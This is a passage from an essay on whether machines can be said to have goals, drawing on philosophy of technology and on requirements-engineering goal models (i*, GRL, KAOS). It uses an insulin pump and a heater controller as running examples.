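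Vermaas and colleagues rank the stances by how much each assumes. The teleological design stance assumes less than the intentional stance because it doesn't require a rational agent. The intentional designer stance assumes more because it involves both a purpose in the thing and a separate, rational designer. So Dennett's simple order, in which an observer whose predictions fail moves from the intentional stance to the design stance and then to the physical stance, no longer holds. When a prediction based on a thing's function fails, an observer can turn to the physical stance or ask what the designer had in mind. For example, European customers find it strange that some websites ask separately for their country and their state, until they suppose that the designer had particular beliefs about where customers live.

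This exposes a gap in Yu's thesis. Reasons and rationales belong to the intentional designer stance, in which the rational agent is the designer. An observer who explains the dose limit by the missed decimal point attributes a worry and a goal to some engineers and a function to a part of the pump, but she does not yet attribute any goal or belief to the pump itself. To do that, she needs a further justification, such as the success of the predictions it allows.

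Vermaas and his co-authors also use the two stances to classify things. They call a thing an instrument if people understand it through the teleological design stance, and a tool if they understand it through the intentional designer stance. The switch in the gas tank is an instrument to the investigators, but an electrician who treats the same switch as made for turning on a light is treating it as a tool. On a strict view, only tools are technical artefacts. A more liberal view also includes instruments, such as a fallen tree that walkers use to cross a stream. The definitions are awkward for a designer who predicts how her own pump will behave from purposes she assigned to it, because she seems to be treating it as an instrument, as if nobody had designed it. Vermaas and his co-authors avoid this by separating her role as predictor from her role as designer, so that as predictor she can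 draw on what she knew and chose as designer.

### Whose reasons

So far the pump has had one set of designers with one reason. In practice, a regulator may require a limit on every pump so that it can compare them, and a hospital may lower the limit to five units so that its nurses have a single number to remember. A wearer frustrated by the limit may see no good reason for it. Yu's main example, a wellness app, has the same difficulty. The app advises people on diet and exercise, keeps their doctors informed and lets their insurers reward them for avoiding expensive procedures. When it suggests a walk, the suggestion may serve both the user's wish to be fit and the insurer's wish to save money, but the same advice will not always serve both.

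The philosopher Amie Thomasson has argued that makers' intentions determine what kind of thing an artefact is. Her original argument featured a lone artisan who makes something new. The artisan decides which features matter, so she can't be completely wrong about what she has made. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas objected in 2009 that in engineering, one person describes the product, another makes it and a third plans the manufacture. Their ideas about it may be incomplete or in conflict even after long teamwork.

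One answer draws on theories of collective intentionality, which concern how people can intend and believe things as a group. In Raimo Tuomela's theory, members of a group can jointly accept a belief and commit themselves to acting on it without every member privately believing it. The reason for the dose limit would then be the one the team accepted when it approved the requirement, even if the programmer thought the limit was pointless. This helps in practice because analysts can look for a decision, which may be recorded in minutes, rather than try to work out what dozens of people privately thought.

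It works less well for people who never joined the team. The hospital that lowered the limit to five had its own reason, and that reason explains the number now stored in its pumps better than anything in the manufacturer's minutes. Thomasson has since moved some way in this direction. By 2014 she thought that whether something is a table or a teapot depends partly on public norms for using such things, and not only on the intentions of individual makers.

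Joseph Pitt, in the Kroes and Verbeek volume, is more sceptical. He argues that so many people make decisions about an artefact, from the first sketch to the marketing, that even if it did embody their values, we would learn almost nothing from saying so. Moses may have wanted to keep certain people off the beaches, but Pitt doubts that anyone could pick out his values from everyone else's in the finished road. This is a good argument against sweeping claims, such as that a pump embodies a concern for safety, but it is much weaker against a claim about one feature and one party. An example is "The manufacturer set the limit at ten to catch missed decimal points, and this hospital lowered it to five to spare its nurses a second number", which is informative and can be checked.

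A feature will have some effects that nobody had a reason to produce. Philip Brey, another contributor to the volume, distinguishes intentional from accidental factors in an outcome. A speed bump and a pothole both make drivers slow down, but only the bump is there for that purpose. If the five-unit limit leads wearers to split their doses, and they lose count of the halves, the limit has contributed to a new kind of mistake. An analyst who looked only for embodied reasons would miss this effect.

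### A share in the action

An artefact that carries people's reasons also makes things happen, and this has tempted some philosophers to call it an agent. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, in their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection, accept the word in two senses. In the first, an artefact is an agent because it has effects, though only in combination with people. Johnson's refrigerator keeps her food cold because she plugs it in and pays the bill, and because the power company's staff come to work. In the second, an artefact acts on someone's behalf. A traffic light does a job that a police officer used to do, which engineers delegated to it by inscribing their intentions in its design.

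Johnson and Noorman regard this second sense as a metaphor and warn against stretching it. A writer who hires a literary agent delegates some responsibility along with the task, and relies on the agent's judgement about how to negotiate. Someone who delegates a task to an artefact hands over only the task. People describe a clock that runs backwards as malfunctioning, not irresponsible. Johnson and Noorman therefore do not attribute to artefacts the kind of autonomy that makes people moral agents, which involves choosing freely and acting for reasons. Responsibility for the result is a separate matter, but their contrast also bears on what it is to have a reason. Suppose that a hospital tells a pharmacist to stop any dose above ten units in case the wearer has missed a decimal point. If a wearer explains that she is about to eat a very large meal and has checked the figure twice, the pharmacist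 can see that the reason for the rule does not apply. The pump will deliver ten units whatever she says, because it contains the rule but not the reason for it.

In an earlier work, *Computer systems*, Johnson went somewhat further, claiming that computer systems have intentionality, although they have no mental states and no intentions to act. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, explains that she means this functionally. Designers build in the way that a system turns inputs into outputs, users supply the inputs, and the behaviour depends on the intentionality of designer, system and user together. In her view, a hammer has no such intentionality because the specification of its task is not part of its make-up. She therefore calls the hammer a "tool", which, confusingly, is nearly the reverse of how Vermaas and his co-authors use the word. Tollon does not object to saying that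 artefacts have effects or act for people, but he would prefer to drop the word "autonomy". Its engineering sense misdescribes how people develop such systems, and its moral sense brings in the dispute about free will.

Peter-Paul Verbeek gives technology a larger role. In *Cyborg intentionality* (2008), he starts from the idea that human experience is always directed at something, and argues that devices can have a directedness of their own. A sound recorder, for example, picks up background noise that people in the room ignore because they are attending to the conversation. When a person reads or listens to such a device's output, the two kinds of directedness combine into what Verbeek calls composite intentionality. A wearer reading the glucose figure on her insulin pump would be an example. He reserves the term hybrid intentionality for cases where technology physically merges with a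 body, as with a pacemaker or an implanted chip. He thinks that a new entity then experiences the world, and that nobody can separate the human share from the technological one. An insulin pump comes close to this, although its wearer can take it off.

Six years later, Verbeek applies a similar idea to morality in his chapter for the Kroes and Verbeek volume. An ultrasound scan that measures the fold at the back of a fetus's neck presents the fetus as a possible patient and its parents as people with a decision to make. Even declining the scan becomes a choice. Verbeek concludes that moral agency arises from the connections between people and things, rather than belonging to either alone, but that this does not make the scanner a moral agent in itself.

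The sound recorder illustrates something real, since anyone can test which sounds a device responds to. But its response to background noise need not reflect anyone's reason, and its designers might gladly have removed it. If this response counts as intentionality, a machine can have intentionality that is independent of its designers' purposes. That would support attributing goals or beliefs to a thing from the outside, whatever its history, but not Yu's claim that machines qualify because of the reasons they embody. Verbeek's hybrid category also faces an objection from within his own school of thought. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* points out that the school takes people and technologies to shape each other from the start, whereas the analysis of hybrids seems to assume something purely human that technology modifies only later.

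### From "made for a reason" to "has that reason"

Someone made the dose limit for a reason. The inference that the pump therefore has that reason, or at least the goal it supports, is partly sound. The stored number ten is a limit on insulin, rather than just a number, because people gave it that job. Their purposes also determine what counts as going wrong, as they did with Dennett's vending machine. Without those purposes, a pump that delivers the larger of the two numbers would simply be a device for giving people at least ten units. This is all derived intentionality, and the design history is enough to establish it.

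Design may also justify some confidence about the future. Ruth Millikan, whose argument Vermaas and colleagues discuss, imagines an organism that has acquired perfectly rational dispositions by accident. She says anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect it to keep behaving rationally. The expectation would be reasonable if engineers or natural selection had designed the organism for rationality. Similarly, the pump's good behaviour last week is better evidence about next week if engineers worked to produce it than if a random fault produced it. This is probably the best support available for Yu's "because", but it covers only conditions the designers prepared for and assumes they succeeded.

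A front door lock does what its owner intends only under limited conditions. A householder fits it to keep burglars out and let her family in. It opens for any key of the right shape, including one a burglar has copied, and stays shut when her daughter has lost her own key. A doorman posted there for the same reason would turn the burglar away and let the daughter in. The lock and the doorman usually produce the same results because the people with the right key are usually the family. But the lock can't register who is at the door, so it can't respond when the key stops being a reliable sign of that.

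The pump with the reversed comparison fails sooner. A wearer who asks for three units receives ten, although the design file gives a good reason for protecting her from overdoses. Anyone who predicted the dose from that reason would be wrong on the first day. Under van de Poel and Kroes's conditions, this pump does not embody the reason, because it lacks the capacity to serve it. If Yu's "embody" carries the same requirement, an analyst has to test a machine, not just read its rationale, to establish that the machine embodies that rationale.

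To say that an insulin pump pursues a goal when conditions change, an analyst would need to find something in the pump that detects when the goal is not being met and then changes what the pump does. Designers can build this in, for example by having the software compare the glucose curve with the dose log. If the insulin did not seem to have arrived, the software would sound an alarm and stop counting the dose as active. The designers would have a reason for adding the comparison, but the comparison itself would set off the alarm, and would do so just as reliably if the design file recording that reason had been lost.

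## Modelling people, machines and organisations as actors in requirements work

In an i* model, the wearer, the nurse and the pump's software are all actors. Yu's 2023 paper gives an actor four properties. It is intentional, because it has goals, beliefs and commitments; autonomous, because it can choose among different ways of reaching a goal; social, because it and other actors depend on each other; and strategic, because it chooses whatever best serves its own interests. All four fit the wearer easily. The software's goal is to keep glucose near the target, and it depends on the sensor for readings and on the wearer to announce her meals. Its interests are whatever the analyst assigns to it, and its autonomy means only that the analyst has not specified how it should reach the goal. Until somebody writes the program, the developers have the freedom to choose.

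### Four kinds of dependency

Yu explains dependencies with the example of someone who wants dinner. If she leaves the cooking to a personal chef, she has a goal dependency on him, and he decides how to meet it. If she hands him a recipe, she has a task dependency. If she wants the meal to be tasty and healthy, she has softgoal dependencies, and the two of them have to keep talking until they agree on what those words mean. If she needs only the ingredients, she has a resource dependency on whoever supplies them.

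The kinds of dependency differ in how much freedom they leave to the actor being relied on. According to Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff (2016), in *iStar 2.0 Language Guide*, goals and softgoals leave the most freedom, tasks leave less and resources leave the least. The guide defines a standard core for the iStar language, which had split into many variants. It also replaces softgoals with "qualities", whose targets may be exact or vague.

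For the insulin pump, the type of dependency determines what counts as a failure. Suppose the cannula slips out. If the wearer depends on the pump for the task "turn the motor far enough for four units", the pump has still done what she relied on it to do. If she depends on it for the goal "four units absorbed", it has failed. i* allows both versions, but they lead to different products, because only the goal dependency gives the developers a reason to look for signs that the insulin has reached her body.

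A complete dependency has five parts: the two actors, the thing one needs from the other, the want that gave rise to the dependency, and the means by which the other actor intends to satisfy it. Dalpiaz and his co-authors count the want, the thing needed and the means as three separate elements even where all three have the same name. The pump's wearer wants insulin in her body, she relies on the pump to deliver a dose, and the pump's means is to turn its motor. An analyst who writes down all three can see that turning the motor does not guarantee that insulin enters her body.

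Two actors can't share a dependency. The wearer and the clinic both need the pump's dose record, but the wearer may still read it on the display when the upload to the clinic fails. The analyst therefore draws a separate dependency for each.

A Strategic Dependency model is a diagram that contains only actors and the dependencies between them. It shows who would suffer if a given actor failed to do what others depend on it for. A Strategic Rationale model also shows the reasoning inside actors. The analyst divides goals and tasks into parts that are all necessary, or into alternatives of which one is enough. She also marks how each alternative affects the softgoals. An alternative "makes" a softgoal if it is sufficient evidence that the actor will get what it wants, and "helps" if it is weak evidence. "Breaks" and "hurts" are the corresponding negative marks. For example, asking the wearer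 to confirm every dose might help safety and hurt ease of use. The analyst can show the reasoning of some actors and not others, which is convenient when she knows a great deal about the pump and little about the clinic.

In most earlier goal models, the analyst chose among the alternatives. Yu and colleagues explain that in i* the choice belongs to the actor whose reasoning the model describes, and that other actors have no direct access to that reasoning. A clinic may therefore adopt the arrangement that suits its staff, even if the wearer would have chosen differently. The 2016 i* guide defines a goal as a state of affairs that an actor wants to achieve, with clear-cut criteria for achievement, but leaves the deeper question "what is a goal?" to a later version.

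### Roles and the Agents that play them

i* has two special kinds of actor. A Role is a set of expectations, such as "nurse on call", and an Agent is something concrete that can meet them, such as a particular nurse, a hospital or a piece of software. The symbols for both started as drawings of a person in a hat. The Role is the view from above, with the label on the hat, and the Agent is the view from the front, with the name on the face.

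Suppose an analyst defines a Role called "decide the dose". The Agent playing it should choose a dose from the glucose reading and the coming meal, allow for insulin that is still active, notice when a dose has had no effect, and be available at night. This Agent could be the wearer, a nurse or the pump's software. The other actors depend on the Role, so the analyst can try each Agent in it without redrawing the rest of the diagram.

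None of the three fits the Role perfectly. The wearer sleeps at night and the nurse goes home. The software is always available, but in the pump described so far it never compares the glucose curve with its own log, so it can't detect that a dose has had no effect. Yu says that such a mismatch appears in the model as an unsatisfied dependency. Here the Role depends on the Agent for "ineffective dose noticed", which nothing in the software provides. The analyst can ask the developers for an alarm, give that part of the Role to the nurse, or drop the expectation and warn the wearer. The Agent can also depend on the Role. For example, a nurse who agrees to decide doses may depend on the Role for the authority to change them.

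Yu expects such gaps to be normal. People treat many of their roles as something to aspire to, and even software that meets every functional requirement may meet requirements such as ease of use only up to a point. But the analyst can see a gap only if she has thought of the expectation. If she never wrote that somebody should notice an ineffective dose, the model with the software in the Role would show every dependency as satisfied. She also has to know what the software does, because the Role doesn't show whether the software compares the curve with the log.

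Researchers disagree somewhat about what an Agent is. Dalpiaz and his co-authors treat Agents as concrete individuals, so they forbid analysts from sorting them into general and special types. Yu's 2024 paper says that Agents are usually classes, and sorts them into types such as machines that learn and machines that do not. Yu's version suits the pump better, because an analyst who is choosing among designs is comparing kinds of pump and has no individual pump yet.

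### Working out who should decide the dose

A diagram full of "helps" and "hurts" does not determine which Agent should play the Role. The Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL), a relative of i* that forms part of an international telecommunications standard, allows the analyst to use numbers instead. Amyot, Ghanavati and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating goal models within the goal‐oriented requirement language*, introduced systematic procedures for analysing such models. Hassine and Hassine (2026), in *Towards Satisfaction Analysis of GRL Model Images Using Vision-Enabled LLMs*, set out the quantitative rules. Every element has a satisfaction value from −100, fully denied, to 100, fully satisfied. Every contribution has a weight in the same range. The value of a target is

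value of target = sum of (weight × value of source) ÷ 100,

and any total above 100 or below −100 is cut back to that limit. In their example, sources worth 75, 25 and −50 contribute with weights of 100, 75 and 50. The exact sum is 68.75, but they give 68. The code of a GRL tool, jUCMNav's *QuantitativeGRLStrategyAlgorithm*, accounts for the difference, since it drops the fraction from each product before adding. The code also holds a total slightly below 100 unless some single source is enough for full satisfaction, so that several partial reasons cannot add up to a complete one.

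GRL has no Roles or Agents and no link for playing a Role (Amyot, 2015, *Goal Modeling Education with GRL*). To use GRL's arithmetic, the analyst has to rewrite the question of who plays the Role "decide the dose" as three alternative tasks for the wearer: work out the dose herself, ask the nurse, or leave it to the software. The analyst sets the task under consideration to 100 and the other two to 0. Each task contributes to three softgoals (safety, little effort and patient control), which in turn contribute to a general softgoal, "good dosing", with weights of 50, 30 and 20.

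All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose that when the software decides, its contributions give safety a value of 60, little effort 80 and patient control −40. Good dosing then comes to (50 × 60 + 30 × 80 + 20 × −40) ÷ 100, which is 30 + 24 − 8, or 46. The table gives the same calculation for all three options and repeats it with the weight of patient control raised from 20 to 40.

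| Who decides | Safety | Little effort | Patient control | Good dosing, control weighted 20 | Good dosing, control weighted 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer | 30 | −40 | 90 | 21 | 39 |
| Nurse | 70 | −20 | −30 | 23 | 17 |
| Software | 60 | 80 | −40 | **46** | 38 |

With control weighted at 20, the software scores far higher than the wearer. The lead changes between 39 and 40, and at 40 the wearer is ahead by one point. Nobody can measure how much a wearer cares about control that precisely, so it would be foolish to choose the wearer on this result. The calculation is more useful for finding which judgement the decision depends on. Here the analyst should go back to the wearers and ask about control, because a modest change in its weight reverses the answer.

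Other weights are matters of fact. The 60 for the software's effect on safety is an estimate of how the pump will perform, and asking wearers what they want will not improve it. Suppose the analyst learns that the software can't detect a slipped cannula and cuts this figure from 60 to 10, leaving control at 20. The software's total falls from 46 to 21, level with the wearer's, and the nurse now leads with 23. The rule treats preferences and estimates the same way, so an analyst should record which is which and get each from someone who would know.

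The sum also lets a gain in one softgoal make up for a loss in another. With a safety value of −20, the software would still score 6 for good dosing, because it saves so much effort. An analyst who finds that unacceptable can specify that good dosing requires all three softgoals, in which case GRL takes the lowest of their values. On the original figures, the wearer and the software then score −40 and the nurse −30. The nurse now wins, although only the type of link has changed and the estimates are the same.

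Dependencies follow another rule, under which an element can't score higher than whatever it depends on. Asking the nurse depends on reaching her. If an analyst gives reaching her a value of 20 because she answers one night call in five, the task's value drops from 100 to 20 and the nurse's total from 23 to about 5. But this treats her as if she always answered and did a fifth of the good, and it shrinks the drawbacks of asking her along with the benefits. On four nights out of five, the wearer would have nobody to decide the dose. A single value hides those nights, which are the ones a safety analyst most needs to examine.

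### Keeping open the choice of what to automate

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the software has goals of its own. The main benefit of treating the software as an actor came earlier, when listing it alongside the wearer and the nurse kept open the choice of what to automate. In Yu's wellness app, the user used to record her own exercise, and an app with sensors can now play that Role. Yu leaves open whether an app or another person would be better at nudging her to exercise. He says this may depend on the context and that people could find out by trial.

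Yu acknowledges that other methods also leave open whether a person or a machine will do a job. Process diagrams and the object models that followed them can do this without attributing goals to anything, because they describe the work separately from the worker. Attributing goals adds the actors' reasons, such as the wearer's wish for control, which turned out to decide the choice between the three Agents.

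Actor modelling differs in practice from techniques that start from a system and its users. Yu observes that use cases, scenarios and business process notations include the system's surroundings but do not necessarily help analysts reconsider the system's boundary. An analyst who begins with a use case called "wearer requests dose from pump" has already assigned the request to the wearer and the delivery to the pump, and the diagram does not prompt her to reconsider, though she still can.

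### What an agent can observe, control and know

An i* analyst can draw a dependency on the pump's software for "four units absorbed", although the software cannot detect whether it has met the goal. KAOS, another goal-modelling framework, has a test that catches this. *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) starts from goals that need several agents, such as safe transportation, which may involve a pilot, an autopilot and a ground tracking system. The analyst splits each goal into subgoals that need fewer agents, until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. An agent is any active component with some choice of behaviour, whether human, software or device. It can monitor one set of variables and control another. To take responsibility for a goal, it must be able to control whatever the goal constrains and monitor everything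 else the goal refers to.

In one of Letier and van Lamsweerde's examples, an aircraft should enable reverse thrust when it is moving on the runway. The analyst can't assign this goal to the autopilot, because the autopilot can't monitor that condition. The analyst therefore substitutes "the wheels are turning" and records the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot can't monitor the wheels directly either, so the analyst assigns a sensor the goal of sending a pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and assigns the autopilot the goal of enabling reverse thrust when it receives the pulse. They note that the assumption is too strong, since a plane may aquaplane on a wet runway.

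The insulin pump's wet patch is a similar case. The software should subtract the insulin that has reached the body from the next dose, but it can monitor only the motor's turns. To give the software a goal it can meet, the analyst has to assume that insulin reaches the body exactly when the motor turns. Writing that assumption down lets people ask when it would be false, and one obvious case is a slipped cannula.

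The formal definition compares two sets of histories, where a history is a sequence of states of the whole system. An agent can realise a goal if some set of rules for its behaviour, based on what it has observed so far, would produce exactly the histories that the goal allows:

RUN(agent) = HIST(goal).

The equality sign means that an agent must be able to produce all the histories the goal allows, not just some of them. For example, a mine controller that should switch on a drainage pump when the water is high, but can't monitor the water level, could satisfy the goal by leaving the switch on permanently. It would still not meet the definition, because the goal also allows histories in which the pump is off while the water is low, and the controller would never produce them. By the same standard, an insulin pump that sounded its alarm all day would not count as able to detect slipped cannulas,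 even though the alarm would be on whenever one slipped.

Letier and van Lamsweerde prove that a goal can be unrealisable for an agent in exactly five ways. The agent may be unable to monitor something it needs to monitor, or to control something it needs to control. The goal may also depend on the future. Software that cannot foresee meals cannot "deliver insulin before each meal", but the wearer can announce each meal and the software can respond to the announcement. Outside circumstances may make the goal unachievable, as an empty reservoir does when the goal is to deliver every dose requested. Finally, the goal may have no deadline. If software must "eventually" warn the wearer, it can put off the warning forever, and nobody can ever show that it has broken its obligation.

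Analysts apply the same test to human and machine agents, and could assign the reverse-thrust goal to the pilot instead of the autopilot. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, call a goal a requirement if a single agent in the software is responsible for it, and an expectation if the responsible agent belongs to the environment. "Subtract the logged dose" is a requirement on the pump's software, and "change the cannula every three days" is an expectation of the wearer. Developers can be held to a requirement, but the software cannot enforce an expectation. In i*, both would be dependencies of the same form, and an analyst would have to check who plays each Role to find out which one relies on a person's memory.

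KAOS is therefore better for checking whether a proposed pump could do its job. It is less useful when the people around the pump want different things, because its goals are properties of the system and do not belong to individual actors. An analyst could first use i* to find out that the wearer wants control and the clinic wants fewer night calls, then choose an arrangement and use KAOS to check whether each agent in it can monitor and control what the goals assigned to it require.

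Lapouchnian and Lespérance (2006), in *Modeling Mental States in Agent-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, keep goals with the individual actors and define them precisely. They translate i* diagrams into CASL, a formal language in which each agent has its own goals and knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation that the agent considers possible. In their example, a meeting scheduler has the goal that a participant attend a meeting, and asks him to attend. If he has no conflicting goal, he adopts this goal too, and each then knows that the other has it. An engineer can use proofs to check whether such exchanges leave every agent with the goals that the design needs.

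This precision limits what the framework can express. Softgoals are too vague for CASL, so the analyst uses them to choose among alternatives and then removes them or replaces them with exact conditions. For instance, phoning everybody about a meeting might be an option only when there are few participants. The basic version of the framework also guarantees that whatever an agent knows is true and that agents never pass on false information, so it can't represent a pump that wrongly thinks a dose has arrived. An engineer would have to describe that pump as knowing that its motor turned but not whether the insulin was absorbed, which is arguably a better description for the person writing the code. Lapouchnian and Lespérance mention more complex versions that allow agents to revise mistaken beliefs.

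### How goal modelling has fared in practice

Researchers have written more about how to build these models than about whether they lead to better systems. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the i\* Framework*, Estrada, Martínez Rebollar and colleagues (2006) wrote that nobody had yet tested the strengths and weaknesses of i* empirically. They worked with a software company that generates programs automatically from models and wanted to know whether i* could supply the first stage of that process. Eight analysts, in three teams that did not communicate with each other, used i* for nine months on three real projects, which concerned technical meetings, golf tournaments and a car rental company. One team already knew i* well, one knew it a little and one did not know it at all.

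The analysts rated i* on nine features and met to agree on each rating. They judged that it was good at expressing what mattered in an organisation and that it fitted the subject matter well. Refinement, repeatability, traceability and the management of complexity were not well supported, and modularity, reusability and scalability were not supported at all. Size was a problem because i* offered no way to divide a large diagram into parts that an analyst could understand or change separately. The car rental model, for example, had an average of 13 actors, 143 dependencies and 219 elements inside the actors.

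The finding on repeatability is most relevant to how analysts attribute goals. When analysts modelled payment for a golf tournament, some represented it as a task that the golfer performs and others as a resource that passes between the golfer and the organisers. These kinds of dependency are supposed to express different amounts of freedom, so if competent people choose different kinds for the same payment, the diagram may reflect the analyst's habits more than the golfer's freedom. The team that knew i* well followed its principles closely but often produced models too abstract to yield software requirements.

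The analysts also found the dependencies useful. An actor on whom many others rely is a possible bottleneck, and one that relies on many others is vulnerable if any of them fails. An actor that many others trust with their goals may have too much responsibility and need help or monitoring. Analysts can find these patterns by looking at the links, and seem to be able to do so even with some disagreement about whether a payment is a task or a resource. The poor ratings depend partly on the setting, because Estrada and colleagues chose the features for their relevance to automatic code generation. A team that used i* only to discuss options with a clinic would need traceability less, although it would still struggle with a diagram of 143 dependencies.

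Reading a finished model is a more limited task and easier to test. Hadar, Reinhartz-Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing the comprehensibility of requirements models expressed in Use Case and Tropos*, ran three experiments with 79 students of information systems. Tropos is a development method that uses i* models. The students matched parts of a model to a written description, answered questions about the model alone, and modified it. They understood the Tropos models better than the use case models but needed more time, so their productivity was similar with both. This is some evidence that people can learn to read diagrams of actors and goals. The experiments did not test whether analysts who include software among the actors make better decisions about what to automate. Testing that would require comparing the systems they chose.

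Few practitioners seem to have taken up the methods. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?*, examined 246 highly cited papers on goal-oriented requirements engineering and sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners. According to a summary with the same title on the software research blog Chuniversiteit, 120 of the papers contained case studies, and about 100 of these (83.3 percent) took place in artificial conditions. Only 23.3 percent of the case studies examined whether an existing approach was useful, while the rest were meant to show that a new one was feasible. About two-thirds of the practitioners who responded knew of the approaches, but few used them. Those with experience of formal approaches saw benefits but worried about scale and extra work. Others said they didn't need such methods or found them too hard to adopt.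 The researchers recruited the practitioners from their own contacts, so awareness in the wider profession may well be lower. The responses also showed little agreement about what a goal is, a question that the iStar 2.0 guide had postponed a year earlier.

Supporters of i* have recognised both problems. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2011 that projects would need evidence that social modelling can handle large models and give analysts valuable new insights, and that early reports were not enough. The 2016 guide was partly a response to slow adoption, and gave newcomers, teachers and toolmakers a common version to work from.

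More recent work has tried to reduce the effort. Hassine and Hassine gave GPT-5.5, a language model that can read images, pictures of GRL diagrams and a reference document on the notation. They tested three diagrams in seven versions each, including crowded layouts and reduced images, and repeated each test five times. GPT-5.5 could generally identify the actors, goals and links, but it made more mistakes on complex diagrams and at low resolution. Whenever it recovered the structure correctly, it also calculated the satisfaction values correctly and found the best strategy. An analyst could therefore test different weights from a picture without learning a specialised tool. The largest of the three diagrams had 37 goals, softgoals and tasks, about a sixth as many elements as the car rental model that Estrada's analysts found hard to manage.

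## Checking whether an attributed goal is right

When the wearer, the nurse and the software competed to decide the insulin dose, the result depended on how much the wearer cared about control, so the analyst had to ask her. Suppose she says she cares a great deal, and the analyst raises the weight of patient control from 20 to 40. Her answer may be unreliable because she has never worn a pump that chooses its own doses, this one will not be on sale for two years, and the nurse who keeps urging her to take charge of her diabetes is sitting beside her. Before anyone designs a pump around the new weight, it would help to know what evidence could show that it is wrong.

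### What people say they want

In *What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering*, Jureta (2017) assumes that nobody can know another person's desires, beliefs and intentions, and works out what follows for people who write requirements. On this assumption, nobody can be certain that an attributed goal is right. For example, a woman might order coffee only because her friend wants to talk, and an observer may conclude that she wants coffee. The observer can ask her, watch her for longer or consult people who know her. Each step may improve the guess, but Jureta thinks no repeatable procedure will turn it into knowledge. If the right requirements are the ones that match what people really want, analysts can never establish that they have them. A pump could then pass every test in its specification and still disappoint the wearer, because the specification misstated what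 the wearer wanted.

Jureta calls this the problem of non-verifiable intentionality and adds five more, all of which affect the wearer's answer. Her answer is uncertain because it concerns what she will want in two years, when the pump exists. It is speculative because she is definite about an experience she has never had. Jureta asks whether anyone in 1995 could have said how many buttons they would like on the front of a smartphone. Her wish may also expire while the developers are working, for instance if she starts working nights and no longer has the patience to decide every dose. She may have distorted her answer because the nurse was in the room. It is probably also incomplete, since people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, such as the glass of juice she keeps by the bed in case her glucose falls.

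Later experiments by Jureta's group give some idea of how much speculation an analyst collects. In *What Lies Behind Requirements?* (2020), Burnay, Bouraga and colleagues told 98 students and staff at the University of Namur that the university was going to replace its online course platform, and asked what they wanted from the new one. The participants wrote 632 statements, but when asked to confirm which ones they actually wanted to pass on, they confirmed only 353. Of the 318 that the researchers could use, 186 described something the writer had never experienced in any system.

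The participants thought these untried wishes were less likely to matter to them in a year than wishes based on experience. The difference was small (an effect size of 0.13, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). Twelve business analysts who rated the same statements saw no clear difference in how long the two kinds would last, so an analyst probably has to ask where a wish came from. Burnay and colleagues measured only what people expected and did not check a year later which wishes still mattered.

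Yu and colleagues, who created i*, accept most of Jureta's premise, including that an analyst can never be certain of an actor's goals. They also expect intentional models to be incomplete and possibly inaccurate, to a different extent for each actor. But they keep goals at the centre of the method, whereas Jureta wants to demote them. The disagreement is mostly about what a goal in a model is for. An analyst's mistaken belief that the wearer wants control can still be useful if it adds an override button to the options people discuss, but a developer who treats that belief as a settled requirement may spend a year solving the wrong problem.

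There may also be no detailed wish to discover. Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of requirements in software development*, considers an organisation whose staff are burning out. It could buy them better tools or hire more people. An analyst can state the goal of reducing working hours, but anything more specific depends on which solution the organisation chooses. If she writes down what a new tool must do, she may be presenting a design decision as a requirement. Similarly, "the wearer wants to confirm every dose" may be the analyst's own idea of how to give the wearer control.

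### Turning a wish into a prediction

Jureta proposes treating each requirement as a hypothesis. The analyst records where the hypothesis came from, how others could repeat its test, and what instrument the test needs, often a prototype. The analyst also records the requirement's age and the risk that it is wrong, because an untested prediction becomes more dangerous the longer people build on it.

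Jureta's example comes from a company that matched businesses needing freight transport with hauliers. One requirement was that customers would enter the details of their own freight, equipment and drivers. The team built a prototype of that step, watched a few prospective customers use it, and interviewed them. Later, some of the people involved asked for features that would let the company's staff enter the details on customers' behalf. Jureta took this as a sign that the requirement might be expiring, because those people evidently expected some customers not to do the work. He also advises analysts to learn the job they are designing for, even if that means working as a novice running coach under an expert.

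For the insulin pump, the analyst could replace "the wearer cares a great deal about control" with "wearers who can override suggested doses will change at least one in ten". She could then lend a prototype to a few wearers under a clinician's supervision and count the doses they change. If they changed one in two hundred, a weight of 40 would look too high, and she would have a reason to revise it. The count would not reveal what any of them felt, and some might value an override that they hardly ever used.

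Jureta bases his case on about a dozen software products and businesses that he helped to design, some of which, he believes, suffered because their requirements mainly recorded what people were thought to want. He acknowledges that he has only personal experience to offer, and he does not compare projects that used his remedy with projects that did not. He also moves too quickly from "nobody can be certain" to "these requirements are of low quality". An engineer can have good evidence of how long a bearing will last without being certain. The remedy does not remove desires from the work either. The freight company designed its whole system to test whether customers would pay less than brokers had charged for similar loads. Its founders got the idea from seeing brokers charge inconsistent prices, but lower prices are worth testing for only if customers want them. These objections still leave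 standing the demand that an attributed goal should lead to some prediction that could fail.

Machines are easier to test in this way than people. A heater controller does not change its behaviour to please a nurse, and an engineer can reset it to the same state and repeat a trial a thousand times. Several groups of researchers have used this advantage to define exactly when behaviour supports attributing a goal.

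### Ten good choices by a heater controller

Suppose a controller reads a room's temperature every hour and switches a heater on or off. An observer checks the controller ten times, sometimes when the room is below 20 degrees and sometimes when it is above. Each time, the controller does what would bring the room closer to 20.

Suppose a thermostat makes ten choices in a row that fit the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. If it switches at random, with an even chance of either choice, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If it has the goal but makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time, the probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The observations therefore favour the goal over random switching by about 600 to 1.

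The controller might instead follow a fixed rule, "on below 20, otherwise off", with the same 5 percent rate of error. The rule also gives the ten choices a probability of 0.60. Another thousand checks would not distinguish the goal from the rule, because both call for the same action at every temperature. The observer has very good evidence against random switching but no evidence favoring the goal over the rule.

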